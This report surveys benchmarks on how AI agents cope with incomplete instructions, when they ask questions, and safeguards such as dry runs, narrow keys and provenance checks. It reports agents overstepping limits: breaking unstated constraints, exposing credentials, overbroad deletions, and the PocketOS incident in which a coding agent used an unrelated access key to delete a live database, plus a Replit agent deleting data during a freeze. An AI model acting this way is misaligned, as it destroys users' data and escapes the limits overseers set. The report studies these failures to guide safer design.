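### Making and sorting the gaps

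*LHAW*, which Scale AI released in February 2026, automates this design. It takes tasks from three existing tests: MCP-Atlas (using online tools), TheAgentCompany (office work in a simulated software firm) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairing real programs).

First, a language model splits each instruction into segments and scores each one for criticality and guessability, as described earlier. In a payroll task, the name of the file to create would score 0 for guessability, because nothing in the folder reveals it. The name of the attendance file scores 0.5, because the agent could list the folder's contents. The program then removes one or two high-priority segments.

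These scores are only predictions. One payroll variant no longer tells the agent to calculate each employee's total earnings, but it still asks for a spreadsheet with a "Total Earnings" column, so a competent agent might manage without the missing words. *LHAW* therefore runs agents on each variant and sorts the gaps by what happens:

- **Outcome-critical:** every run fails.
- **Divergent:** at least one run succeeds, but the runs end differently.
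- **Benign:** every run succeeds in the same way.
- **New task:** every run fails in the same way.

As printed, the definitions overlap, because every "new task" also counts as outcome-critical. The "new task" category is meant for deletions that leave a different but complete request. For example, "find all users aged 18 to 34" might become "find all users". An agent that lists everybody has followed the new instruction, but the original checker marks its answer wrong.

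To separate the two categories, a judge model reads the shortened instruction and the final responses, then decides whether all the runs reached the same answer and whether that answer completes the instruction without added assumptions. If both are true, *LHAW* discards the variant. Suppose the soup agent's instruction lost "for six people" and the agent bought food for four in every run. The runs would agree, but they would all rest on an assumption, so the gap should stay in the test as outcome-critical.

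Of 233 variants made from 13 office tasks, *LHAW* labels 146 as outcome-critical, 54 as divergent, 15 as benign and 18 as new tasks. These labels are rough because they rest on three runs per variant, and an agent that succeeds 30% of the time will fail all three runs about a third of the time.

### What the questions recovered

*LHAW*'s main score, pass@3, counts a task as solved if at least one of three runs succeeds. The table shows this score for four of the five models tested on 100 MCP-Atlas variants. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

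| Model | Complete | Gap, no questions | Gap, questions allowed | Questions in 300 runs | Questions per extra task solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | about 207 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 186 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | about 484 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | about 139 | 7 |

Opus 4.5 recovered 31 of the 53 points it had lost, or 58%. The true share may be higher, because *LHAW* kept only tasks that Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had each solved at least once. This selection guaranteed their 100% scores, and a fresh set of runs would probably have scored a little lower.

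GPT-5.2 gained about as much as the two Claude models but asked more than twice as many questions. *LHAW* reports the gain per question, which is the points gained divided by the total number of questions, as 0.15 for Opus 4.5, 0.17 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.07 for GPT-5.2. This measure depends on the size of the test, because an agent that behaved the same way on twice as many tasks would ask twice as many questions for the same percentage gain, and its figure would halve. The number of questions per extra task solved would stay the same.

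On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 rose from 69% without questions to 91% with them, slightly above its 88% on the complete tasks. Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 79%, but it asked a question in only 11% of cases, compared with 81% for GPT-5.2. Its result is therefore weak evidence of how much answers would have helped it, and the difference between the two models' gains may have causes other than how well they use answers.

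GPT-5.2's gain may also be inflated. Without asking questions, it solved none of the 31 outcome-critical variants and all of the other 69, as one would expect if its own failures had determined which variants counted as outcome-critical. Some of those failures would then have been bad luck, and GPT-5.2 would have solved a few of the tasks on a second attempt without asking questions. The other three models solved between 26% and 45% of the same variants without asking.

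Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question on SWE-Bench Pro, yet its partial-credit score rose by 7.0 points when questions were allowed. The cause may have been chance, or the prompt that came with the question tool, which warned agents that information might be missing and that the grader required exact answers. Either way, a gain of that size is not good evidence that questions helped. The gains in full success on TheAgentCompany were only 4 to 7 points, and agents there also failed many tasks when no information was missing, which questions could not fix.

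### Telling the agent how busy the user is

On MCP-Atlas, *LHAW* also varied what Sonnet 4.5 was told about the user. When told nothing about the user, the model asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points of partial credit. When told the user was ready to answer, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points. When told the user was very busy, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points.

The returns from asking more questions diminished quickly. The 80 extra questions to the waiting user added 2.3 points, while dropping 62 questions for the busy user lost 6.6. Sonnet 4.5 was also reasonably selective about when to ask. It asked 0.99 times per run when the gap was outcome-critical and the user was waiting, but only 0.22 when the gap was benign and the user was busy.

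The notes described the user's availability, but they also gave the model instructions. The first told it not to guess, and the other told it to make reasonable assumptions about minor details. The experiment therefore shows that Sonnet 4.5 follows such instructions, but not whether it would ask fewer questions if it only saw a full calendar.

### Faults in the questions, and vague wording

Among runs in which the agent asked questions, a judge model faulted their wording in 97% of GPT-5.2's runs and 45% of Gemini 3 Flash's. The most common fault was combining several questions in one. Counting this as a fault conflicts with the earlier case for batching, but combining questions does cause a problem if the user answers only one part and the agent doesn't notice.

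Other faults are harder to defend. Averaged over the models, agents asked about the wrong thing in 41% of the runs with questions and asked too little in 26%. Among failed runs, these rates were 58% and 48%. Bad questions probably caused some of those failures, but hard tasks could also lead to both bad questions and failures.

*LHAW* created most of its gaps by deleting details, but it also tried replacing them with vague words. Gemini 3 Flash solved 29.6% of the office variants after a deletion and 19.2% after a vague replacement. *LHAW* suggests that a phrase like "the file" leads an agent to confidently make a wrong assumption, while a deletion may leave a noticeable gap. For example, one deletion produced the instruction "Make sure all cell values are in their cells", which is odd enough that a careful reader would question it.

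*AM-Bench* found the opposite on average. Vague wording can narrow the options or hide the gap, so the effect probably depends on the words the tester chooses. *LHAW*'s comparison also used only one model and 13 original tasks.

### Detecting, asking and using the answer

A rise in the final score doesn't show which part of the process worked, so Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested three abilities separately in *Ambig-SWE*: noticing that an instruction is incomplete, asking for the missing details, and using them. They took 500 software problems from SWE-Bench Verified and had GPT-4o shorten each description, mostly by cutting code and error messages.

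To test detection, they gave agents either the full or the shortened description and made questions optional. A neutral prompt told the agent it could ask if anything was unclear, and a stronger one told it that asking was critical to success. The table shows how often the agents asked.

| Model | Neutral, shortened | Neutral, full | Strong, shortened | Strong, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
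| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Under the stronger prompt, only Sonnet 4 became better at telling the two kinds of description apart without asking more needless questions. The same prompt led Llama to ask about nearly everything and DeepSeek to ask about almost nothing. The test counted only questions in the first three turns, so an agent that explored the code first and asked later would have appeared to miss the gap.

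The experiment on final success required agents to ask questions, so its results don't show what they would have gained if they could choose whether to ask. After asking, Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score on the full descriptions, and Llama reached 54% of its own. These percentages compare final scores, so they don't measure how much of the loss the questions recovered. An agent that scored 70% on full descriptions and 55% on shortened ones would reach 79% on this measure without asking anything.

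Agents also had to use the information they obtained. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 extracted almost the same amount, as measured by how far the answers changed a numerical representation of the task, but Sonnet solved 39.6% of the problems and Haiku 26.8%. Qwen 3 Coder asked about six questions per problem, 50% more than Sonnet 4. When the user told it which files to change, it often still searched the code for them. Sonnet 4 tended to look through the code first and ask only about what it couldn't find there.

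### A separate agent for noticing gaps

A coding agent may do better when a second agent watches for missing information. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on shortened problems from SWE-Bench Verified. A single agent that could ask questions solved 61.2% of them. Adding a second agent that read the work history and looked for gaps raised this to 69.4%.

Daniel Vaughan's *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog post about the experiment, reports scores of 54.8% with no questions and 70.4% with the full description. The single agent therefore recovered 41% of the 15.6-point loss, and the pair recovered 94%.

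The pair also chose well when to ask. It asked questions on 68.8% of the problems, averaging 3.06 on each. Of the remaining problems, it solved 76.9%, while the agent without questions solved 77.6%. The figures imply that on the problems where the pair asked, success rose from about 44% to 66%.

Why the pair did better is less clear. Separating the two jobs may have improved detection, but the timing also differed. The single agent asked 44% of its questions late in the work, while the pair asked 85% in the early and middle stages. A second agent also adds computing time, which could have helped in other ways. To isolate the effect of separation, a tester would have to give both systems the same number of questions and similar computing time.

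Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, reached the same 69.4% in the two-agent system. But it asked questions on 87% of the problems and averaged 8.71 questions, nearly three times as many as Claude. The success rates alone would make the two systems look equally good to work with.

### When the answer arrives

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured the effect of when agents receive missing information on 84 of *LHAW*'s variants. They prevented agents from asking questions and inserted the information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the usual number of actions.

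On MCP-Atlas, the benefit of learning a missing goal fell fastest as the work progressed. Agents scored 0.78 if they learned it after 10% of the work, 0.50 after 30% and 0.39 after 70%, compared with 0.40 if they never learned it. The benefit of learning the number of guests would probably fall quickly too, since nearly every amount in the order depends on it.

Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs, such as which file to use, keeps its value until about halfway through a task. Their figures support this only weakly. Agents scored an average of 0.46 when they got the answer after 10% of the work, but 0.36 when they got it after 30% or 50%, compared with 0.33 when they got no answer. Each average came from at most 28 combinations of task and model. A late answer can still help. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learned a missing constraint after 90% of the work scored 0.68,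 compared with 0.56 if they never learned it.

In a separate experiment, agents could ask questions whenever they liked. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, with its first question on average 43% of the way through. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, at about the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On the same office benchmark, *LHAW* reported asking rates of 87%, 79% and 32% for these models, respectively. The tasks were not identical, but *LHAW* also warned agents that information might be missing, which ordinary users don't usually do, and this probably explains part of the difference.

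### Newer models

The models in those experiments are now old. The best recent evidence comes from a harder test, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026). Each of its 300 programming and database tasks has three to five gaps, and the agent must fill all of them to succeed. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if reference models almost always failed it without the missing information and at least one model usually solved it with all of that information.

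Most of the gaps become apparent only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had the task description alone. An agent that asks all its questions in one message at the start would therefore do badly here.

In the original experiment, Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks with full information and 39.3% when it had to ask for what was missing. Part of this drop follows from the number of gaps. If an agent resolves each of four gaps 60% of the time, independently, it resolves all four in only 13% of runs. Over three runs, it has a 34% chance of resolving all four at least once.

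Newer models do much better. In early December 2026, the ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page showed that Meta's Muse Wonder solved 79.7% of all the tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 solved 77.3% and GPT-6 Astra 65.3%, compared with 9.7% for GPT-5.4. The size of the improvement is uncertain. Opus 4.6 scores 38.3% in the ranking but averaged about 24% in the original paper, so the test conditions have probably changed. Two-thirds of the tasks are also public, so developers could train on them.

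A shrinking share of the remaining failures occurs because models can't do the underlying work. Scale Labs reports that the leading models now solve about 99% of complete tasks in a revised version of SWE-Bench Pro.

Success also depends heavily on the harness. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran the same kind of tasks in commercial programming agents. With its standard settings, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 7% of them. A strict instruction to ask questions raised this to 53%, and the average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. The best instructions the study found for Claude Code with Opus 4.7 raised its success only from 3% to 15%. Both models solve about 40% in the plainer harness used for the ranking, so a developer can't assume that a model's score will carry over to a different product.

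### Who answers the questions

Every test also depends on its simulated user. *LHAW* uses a language model that has the complete instruction and supplies the exact missing value when asked. *HiL-Bench* uses a stricter system, which returns a stored answer if the question matches a gap and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". This is easy to repeat and score, but a real colleague would not respond that way. *ClarEval* (2026), a test with short programming problems, also uses fixed rules to decide whether to answer a question. A judge model agreed with the rules in 193 of 200 cases, so the two scoring methods are consistent, but this agreement does not show that the simulated user is realistic.

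The simulated user can also have information that the full description lacks. In *Ambig-SWE*, it had the names of the files that needed changing, even when the full description didn't include them. An agent that asked for those names could end up with more information than one that started with the full description, so questions might appear to recover more than was removed.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes useful precautions for simulating a user. The simulated user stays the same for every agent, sees only the messages meant for users, and stops after ten follow-up messages. It must also take only questions, not facts, from the agent's last message. Otherwise, an agent could write "As you said, there are four guests" and the simulated user might accept the claim.

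Scale Labs describes SWE-Interact, in which a simulated user starts with a vague request, inspects the work and reveals further requirements along the way. The best models solved roughly half of the tasks when they received all the requirements at once, but only a quarter when the user revealed them gradually.

### What a fair test reports

Measuring what questions recover requires the agent's success rate with the complete instruction, with the gap, and with the gap and questions allowed. The gain from questions can mislead if reported alone. On *LHAW*'s outcome-critical office tasks, GPT-5.2 rose from 0% to 18.4% with a harness that made it plan first, and from 5% to 17.5% with the ordinary harness. The gain was 5.9 points larger with the planning harness, but the final success rates were less than one task apart.

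The report should include success on a single run as well as pass@3. An agent that succeeds half the time will pass at least once in three independent runs 87.5% of the time, but a user who asks it to order dinner will run it only once.

A report of these scores should include the number of questions asked and the benefit per question. Methods that ask very different numbers of questions are easier to compare if each has the same limit. *CONTRA* (2026), a method for choosing questions in programming, was compared with its rivals under a limit of five questions. A tester could also repeat the comparison with limits of one, three and five to see when further questions stop helping.

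Evaluations most often omit the condition in which the instruction is complete and a user is available to answer questions. *LHAW* doesn't test it, but its benign variants come closest. On the 20 benign variants from MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2's success fell from 95% to 85% when it was allowed to ask questions. The difference is only two tasks, but it is a reason to check whether unnecessary questions do harm.

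The test should also reflect how often real instructions have a gap that matters. *Ambig-SWE* used about equal numbers of full and shortened descriptions. With a moderately worded prompt, Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the right choice 84% of the time, asking questions on 91% of the shortened descriptions and 24% of the full ones. If only 100 of 1,000 instructions had a serious gap, the same agent would ask questions on 91 of those and 216 of the other 900, so 70% of its interruptions would be needless. Claude Sonnet 4 with the strong prompt would ask questions on 82 and 27 respectively, so a quarter of its interruptions would be needless.

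## Handling missing permissions and limits

A missing limit is easier to overlook than a missing amount because the agent can finish the job without it. For example, the agent can order all the groceries without knowing that one of the saved cards belongs to an employer.

A good guess is also less useful for filling in a missing permission than a missing amount. The agent has reason to buy 1.2 litres of stock if most recipes like this one use that much. But if most hosts would like wine with dinner, that is evidence of what the user wants, not authorisation to spend £15 on a bottle. Permission depends on what somebody with the authority to give it has said or plainly implied. "Order what I need" covers the carrots but not the wine, even if the user would enjoy it.

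### Finishing the task and breaking the limits

Huang and colleagues built *AM-Bench*, released in October 2026, partly to find out what agents do when a limit is missing. Each of its 48 tasks has a complete version and six others in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. Five models (two from DeepSeek, two versions of GPT-5.6, and GLM-5.3) attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. A program checked separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it kept to the constraints in the complete version. A run counted as a success only if it passed both checks.

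| Version of the request | Finished | Kept to the constraints | Both | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
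| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Agents rarely finished the task when the request left out the goal. In some of those failures, the agent had sensibly asked a question, but the test provided no answer. When the request left out the constraints, agents finished slightly more often than they did with the complete request, but every finished run broke at least one constraint.

A user who checks only the result may not notice that the agent broke a constraint. In an access-log analysis task, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote twelve byte-identical reports, six from complete requests and six from requests with ambiguous constraints. The agent had broken a constraint in five of the twelve runs.

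The harness had a large effect on how often agents asked. All four harnesses ran the same five models, but averaged over the six incomplete versions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in the NullClaw harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in the other three. But no combination of model and harness ever succeeded when the constraints were missing.

Huang and colleagues also estimated how much answers would have helped. For each run in which the agent asked a question, they substituted the average result for the same task, model and harness when the request was complete. The estimated success rate rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when constraints were missing, because agents rarely asked questions in those runs. The 3.2% is on the high side, since the estimate ignores any constraint the agent broke before it asked.

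### Rules that nobody stated

One could object that the test is unfair because it graded agents on rules they hadn't been given. The details of the tasks strengthen this objection. In one task, the agent had to find three times for a meeting and draft an invitation. The complete request prohibited opening "validation packets", and the description of the tool for opening them warned that it exposed protected credentials and wasn't needed. The version with missing constraints removed both warnings and included an instruction to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful." Given that version, a careful human assistant might well have opened the packet too.

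Once an agent has read a user's credentials, they are in its records. This breaches the user's security even if nobody told the agent to leave the credentials alone.

The zero is a fair estimate of what happens when a user omits a limit and leaves tempting tools available, but it is poor evidence that agents are reckless. In tasks like this one, they couldn't have known the packet was off limits until they opened it. A test of judgement would remove only the prohibition and keep the accurate description of the tool, to see whether agents open something labelled as containing credentials that the task doesn't need.

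Agents did better with complete requests, keeping to the constraints in 98.7% of runs. The combination of clear prohibitions and accurate tool descriptions therefore worked well, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

### The wrong target, or too much of the right one

An agent can also do damage while carrying out an operation the user requested. It may delete the wrong file, or a whole folder when the user meant one file in it. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured both errors in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, using a test called UnderSpecBench. It has 69 families of software maintenance tasks, such as deleting an old branch of a project or undoing a release. Each family is based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour.

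They wrote 32 versions of every instruction, for a total of 2,208, and varied three things:

- **Intent:** how clearly the instruction states the intended action, in four levels.
- **Target:** how precisely it identifies the object, in four levels from a full, unique name to phrases like "the old one" that fit several objects.
- **Reach:** whether a mistake would stay contained or affect a shared or live system, in two levels.

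These three factors, the action, the object and the surroundings, follow a US standard for access control. Under that standard, a system needs to know all three, as well as who is acting, before it can authorise anything. The person acting stayed the same throughout.

The agents ran in sealed containers with nobody approving their commands. A program compared the system before and after each run to see what the agent had changed. The table shows how the pooled results changed between the clearest and least clear wording, or between contained and far-reaching effects. The last three columns count only runs in which the agent acted.

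| What varied | Agent acted | Right action and nothing more | Wrong target | Too broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Intent | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
| Reach | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

Unclear targets did the most harm. The fall to 8.6% is not that surprising, because an agent that picks one of several equally plausible branches will usually pick the wrong one. It matters more that agents still acted in 59.5% of runs with the vaguest targets, when they could have asked which object the user meant.

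Reach made almost no difference. This isn't a fault when the request is clear, since an agent clearly asked to change a live system should change it. But these averages also include vague requests, for which a larger possible loss should have made agents more cautious. Reach had only two levels, so its contrast was a weaker test than the other two.

Agents asked more questions as the target became less certain, but they didn't consistently ask more as the intent became vaguer or the reach grew. Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent can easily form a question when the target is missing, such as "Which branch?", while a dangerous setting doesn't indicate which fact is missing. This explanation also fits the low rate of questions about missing constraints in AM-Bench.

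Ji and colleagues report that agents went beyond at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. They also give this headline range as a share of all runs, but the correct range for all runs is 27.0% to 46.3%. With Claude Haiku 4.5 in the OpenCode harness, for example, 19.8% of all runs were safe successes and 27.9% overstepped, so the agent overstepped in 27.9 ÷ 47.7, or 58%, of the runs in which it acted. Ji and colleagues' column for runs with neither a correct action nor a violation also can't be right as they define it, because adding it to the other two categories gives totals of 115% to 121%.

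The test covered five combinations of harness and model, using Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek V4. The first two are small, and larger current models may do better.

### The PocketOS deletion

Ji and colleagues give the case of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, as an example of the danger. According to the AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026.

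The most detailed accounts come from the customer and the hosting company, and each had a reason to blame others. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a problem with its login details and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume, using an access key it found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

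In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives the hosting company Railway's explanation of the incident. He confirms that the agent found the key on the user's machine and that the key gave access to the whole account. He says the deletion was immediate because Railway's API carried out deletions at once, while its dashboard held them for 48 hours so that users could undo them.

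Crane had created the key to manage web addresses and wrote that Railway's keys couldn't be restricted. Abdelwahab says that narrower keys existed, but admits that the process for creating a key didn't make the choice obvious and led users towards the broadest kind.

Crane published his account while the company was working from a three-month-old backup, so it makes the loss sound permanent. Railway later recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) also reports the recovery, citing a message Crane posted on 27 April. Before the recovery, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings.

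The case is only partly an example of an unstated limit. Nobody had told the agent not to delete Railway volumes, but according to Crane, its standing instructions told it never to guess and not to run destructive git commands unless the user asked. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. That list is weak evidence of why it deleted the volume, because a model can produce a plausible confession whatever the cause.

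An earlier case is a clearer example of a stated limit that failed. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems. The 98.7% in AM-Bench suggests that agents usually follow written limits, but that isn't reliable enough for an action like deleting a company's records.

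### Safeguards and their costs

The simplest safeguard is for the agent to check before it acts. Before deleting a volume, for example, it can check which systems use it. This takes an extra step or two, and checking can itself break a limit. With GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness, agents exposed secret or internal data in 95% of the missing-constraint runs that Huang and colleagues examined in detail. An agent should therefore inspect what it is about to change and leave alone other files that merely look useful.

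The agent should also name the exact target. If the user asks it to delete "the old branch", the agent should find the branch's full name, use it in the command and report it. A command that deletes everything matching "old" may be shorter, but it can also delete branches the user wanted to keep. If several branches fit the description, the agent has to ask, which delays the work.

Many tools offer a **dry run**, which lists what a command would change without changing it. This catches both wrong targets and overbroad commands, but only if somebody reads the list and the agent then continues. In OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini ended 25.7% of all runs with a plan, a report or a dry run, without doing the task or asking a question. It asked questions in 10.5% of runs there, compared with 31.8% in OpenAI's own harness. Ji and colleagues suspect that this is because OpenAI's harness has a built-in way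 to ask the user, though they didn't test this. A developer can require the agent to follow every dry run with either the action or a question.

**Reversible actions** protect the user even if the agent has completely misunderstood the instructions. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions made by programs. The delay also applies to data the user meant to delete, which takes up storage for two more days. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be usefully delayed or can't be undone at all. Recovery also takes time, as it did for the rental firms.

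Narrow access limits what an agent can do, whatever the model's judgement. If the key works only in the test environment, the agent can't delete the live database with it. But somebody has to set up the permissions, and the agent will get stuck more often. The PocketOS agent got stuck and went looking for another key, so a narrow key helps only if the agent can't get a broader one. Railway now recommends a connection for agents that leaves no key on the user's machine. The user chooses which projects the agent can reach, and the access expires after a short time.

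Developers can also have a person approve each action, but approval fatigue makes this unreliable when requests are frequent. The kind of system the agent is changing can help developers decide where to require approval. Ji and colleagues found that agents acted too broadly in 14% to 38% of runs on tasks that change one contained object, such as a branch. The rate rose to 60% for tasks involving software deployment and traffic routing, and to 77% for tasks involving shared infrastructure settings. They therefore recommend full autonomy only for the contained tasks.

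### Tracing each detail to its source

A more systematic safeguard is **provenance analysis**, which traces where something came from. She and colleagues apply it to agents with a program called ProvenanceGuard, which checks each action before the harness runs it. It skips tools that only read information and asks a language model three questions about the rest:

1. Does this tool help with the step that the agent is working on? If the user wants to request $30 from a friend, a tool that sends money fails this check.
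2. Can each value be traced to the user's request or to an earlier tool result? It doesn't have to appear there word for word. For example, $1,700 is acceptable if the user owes two months' rent at $850. Text that the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email, needs no source.
3. Does the context leave only one reasonable action? The model answers this without seeing what the agent proposed, so that it doesn't simply justify the agent's choice.

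If the answer to any question is no, the program blocks the action, and the agent can then ask the user.

The tests of ProvenanceGuard used recorded runs from two existing collections and eleven models as checkers. The comparison method asked the same models, in a single step, whether the action matched what the user wanted. On requests chosen because they lacked information, the comparison method missed 44.3% of the 148 bad runs and ProvenanceGuard missed 2.1%. On ordinary office tasks, the comparison method missed 32.4% of the 62 bad runs and ProvenanceGuard missed 18.7%, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed slightly more with ProvenanceGuard than with the comparison method.

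The evidence is less clear on how often the program stops an agent needlessly. On runs that people had judged to be fine, needless stops rose from 10.9% to 14.5%, and with GPT-5 as the checker they rose from 1.2% to 7.1%. Neither increase was statistically significant, but there were only 34 such runs, so the test could easily have missed a real increase. On 326 successful office runs, the program stopped the agent 13.0% of the time, compared with 31.2% for the comparison method.

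Each case took an average of 3.6 model calls. With the commercial models whose costs the study measured, a case cost about one US cent, compared with 0.3 cents for the single-step check. The delay averaged 2.9 seconds with a fast commercial model and 7.5 seconds with a small model run on the researchers' own computer. These delays are acceptable before a payment but would be irritating before every minor edit.

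Provenance analysis doesn't establish whether an agent has permission to use a value. The PocketOS agent's access key had a traceable source, a file on the user's machine, but nobody had given the agent that key for this purpose. A developer could add a stricter rule for sensitive values, such as keys, bank details and spending limits, and accept them only from the user. ProvenanceGuard also allows all read-only tools, so it wouldn't stop an agent from opening a file of credentials. It compares each action with the agent's own plan, so a wrong action can pass if the plan is wrong.

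The third question uses the same strict definition of underspecification, under which the choice of onion would be a gap. For the soup, the check should block an action only when the alternatives differ in a way the user would care about.

### The soup order

Suppose the agent has filled in the shop's order form and is about to pay. It can trace each detail as follows, with invented values:

| Detail | Value | Where it came from | What the agent should do |
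|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Lentils | The recipe card | Continue |
| Amount | 250 g | Four guests, confirmed by the user | Continue |
| Delivery | Saturday morning | "Saturday's dinner" | Continue |
| Address | A holiday cottage | The user's previous order | Check the calendar, then ask if still unsure |
| Card | An employer's card | The shop's default setting | Ask |
| Note to the driver | "Please ring the bell" | The agent wrote it | Continue, since it needs no source |

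The address and the card both have a source, but the user didn't choose either one for this dinner. An agent that checked only whether the fields were filled would have no reason to stop at either.

The basket may also contain items the agent didn't add. Suppose the user's partner has already put in £21 of weekly shopping, and the soup ingredients come to £11.40. Paying for the whole basket would cost £32.40, which is within the £40 the user agreed the agent could spend without asking, so the limit wouldn't prevent the mistake. The agent should list the items it added and pay only for those. The checkout page works as a dry run because it shows the items, address, card and total before payment.

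If the address is wrong, the agent should change it for this order only. Changing the account's default address would also send next week's shopping to the wrong place, because later orders use the same setting. If the shop offers free cancellation, the order itself is reversible.

Narrow access would mean a shop login with a £40 spending limit and no access to the user's bank account or email. If a delivery fee brings the total to £41, the agent has to go back to the user over £1, which is inconvenient. The agent also couldn't search old emails for a guest's dietary needs. This is a real loss, though asking the user is a better way to find out.

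None of these safeguards would reveal that a guest is allergic to celery, a common ingredient in stock, so the agent still has to ask about allergies before it orders.

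## Stopping a wrong guess from spreading

A wrong guess can pass every check on an agent's later actions if those checks assume the guess is right. Suppose ten people are coming on Saturday, but the soup agent assumes four without asking and plans everything else correctly for that number.

| What the agent settles | Its plan for four | What ten people need | Why the plan looks right |
|---|---|---|---|
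| Lentils | 250 g | 625 g | Recipes for four use about this much |
| Stock | 1.2 litres | 2.85 litres | It suits the amount of lentils |
| Pot | 3 litres | At least 6 litres, or two pots | All the soup fits |
| Heating and simmering | 35 minutes | 50 minutes | The time is right for this much soup |
| Grocery order | £11.40 | A larger order | It matches the list and is under the £40 limit |

The user may not discover the mistake until Saturday evening, when there is only enough soup to give each guest 40% of a portion. A provenance check at checkout could catch it sooner, but only if it traced the 250 g of lentils back to a guest count that nobody had given.

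### One guess, many consequences

The number of guests determines the amounts, which determine the size of the pot and the shopping list, and the list determines the order. The volume of soup also determines how long it takes to heat, and so when the user has to start cooking. Other gaps affect far less. The colour of the lentils affects one line of the order and the simmering time, and the choice between smooth and coarse soup affects only the blending.

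Small chances of error add up quickly over a whole plan. If an agent fills ten independent gaps and is right 95% of the time on each, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To raise the overall chance to 95%, the agent would have to be right about 99.5% of the time on each gap.

This calculation assumes that one error doesn't make others more likely, which is often false. Suppose the soup plan contains ten values. One is the number of guests, and six follow from it: the lentils, carrots, stock, bread, pot and heating time. The other three are separate guesses about the lentil colour, the texture and the delivery slot. If the agent does its arithmetic correctly, only four guesses can go wrong, so the chance that everything is right is 0.95⁴, or 81%. The plan fails less often than it would with ten independent gaps, but its failures are much larger on average because a wrong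 number of guests makes seven values wrong at once. The average number of wrong values is therefore 0.5 in both cases.

The same arithmetic shows which gap to settle first. If the agent's guess about the guests is right only 80% of the time, as in the earlier examples, the whole plan's chance of being right falls to 69%. Asking about the guests raises it to 86%, while asking about the lentil colour raises it only to 72%.

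A gap with few dependents, such as a guest's allergy, can still be urgent if one dependent is hard to undo. The answer about allergies depends on who is coming. If the user checks with four guests and then invites six more, the agent can no longer rely on the earlier answer, so it should ask about both together: "Who is coming, and have you checked with them about allergies?"

### Mistakes that follow from mistakes

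Errors cluster in real agents' work too. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and biological data analysis. In software engineering, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Multiplying the risks of each step as if they were independent is therefore a poor way to model a long task. These figures don't prove that each error caused the next, because hard tasks produce more errors throughout.

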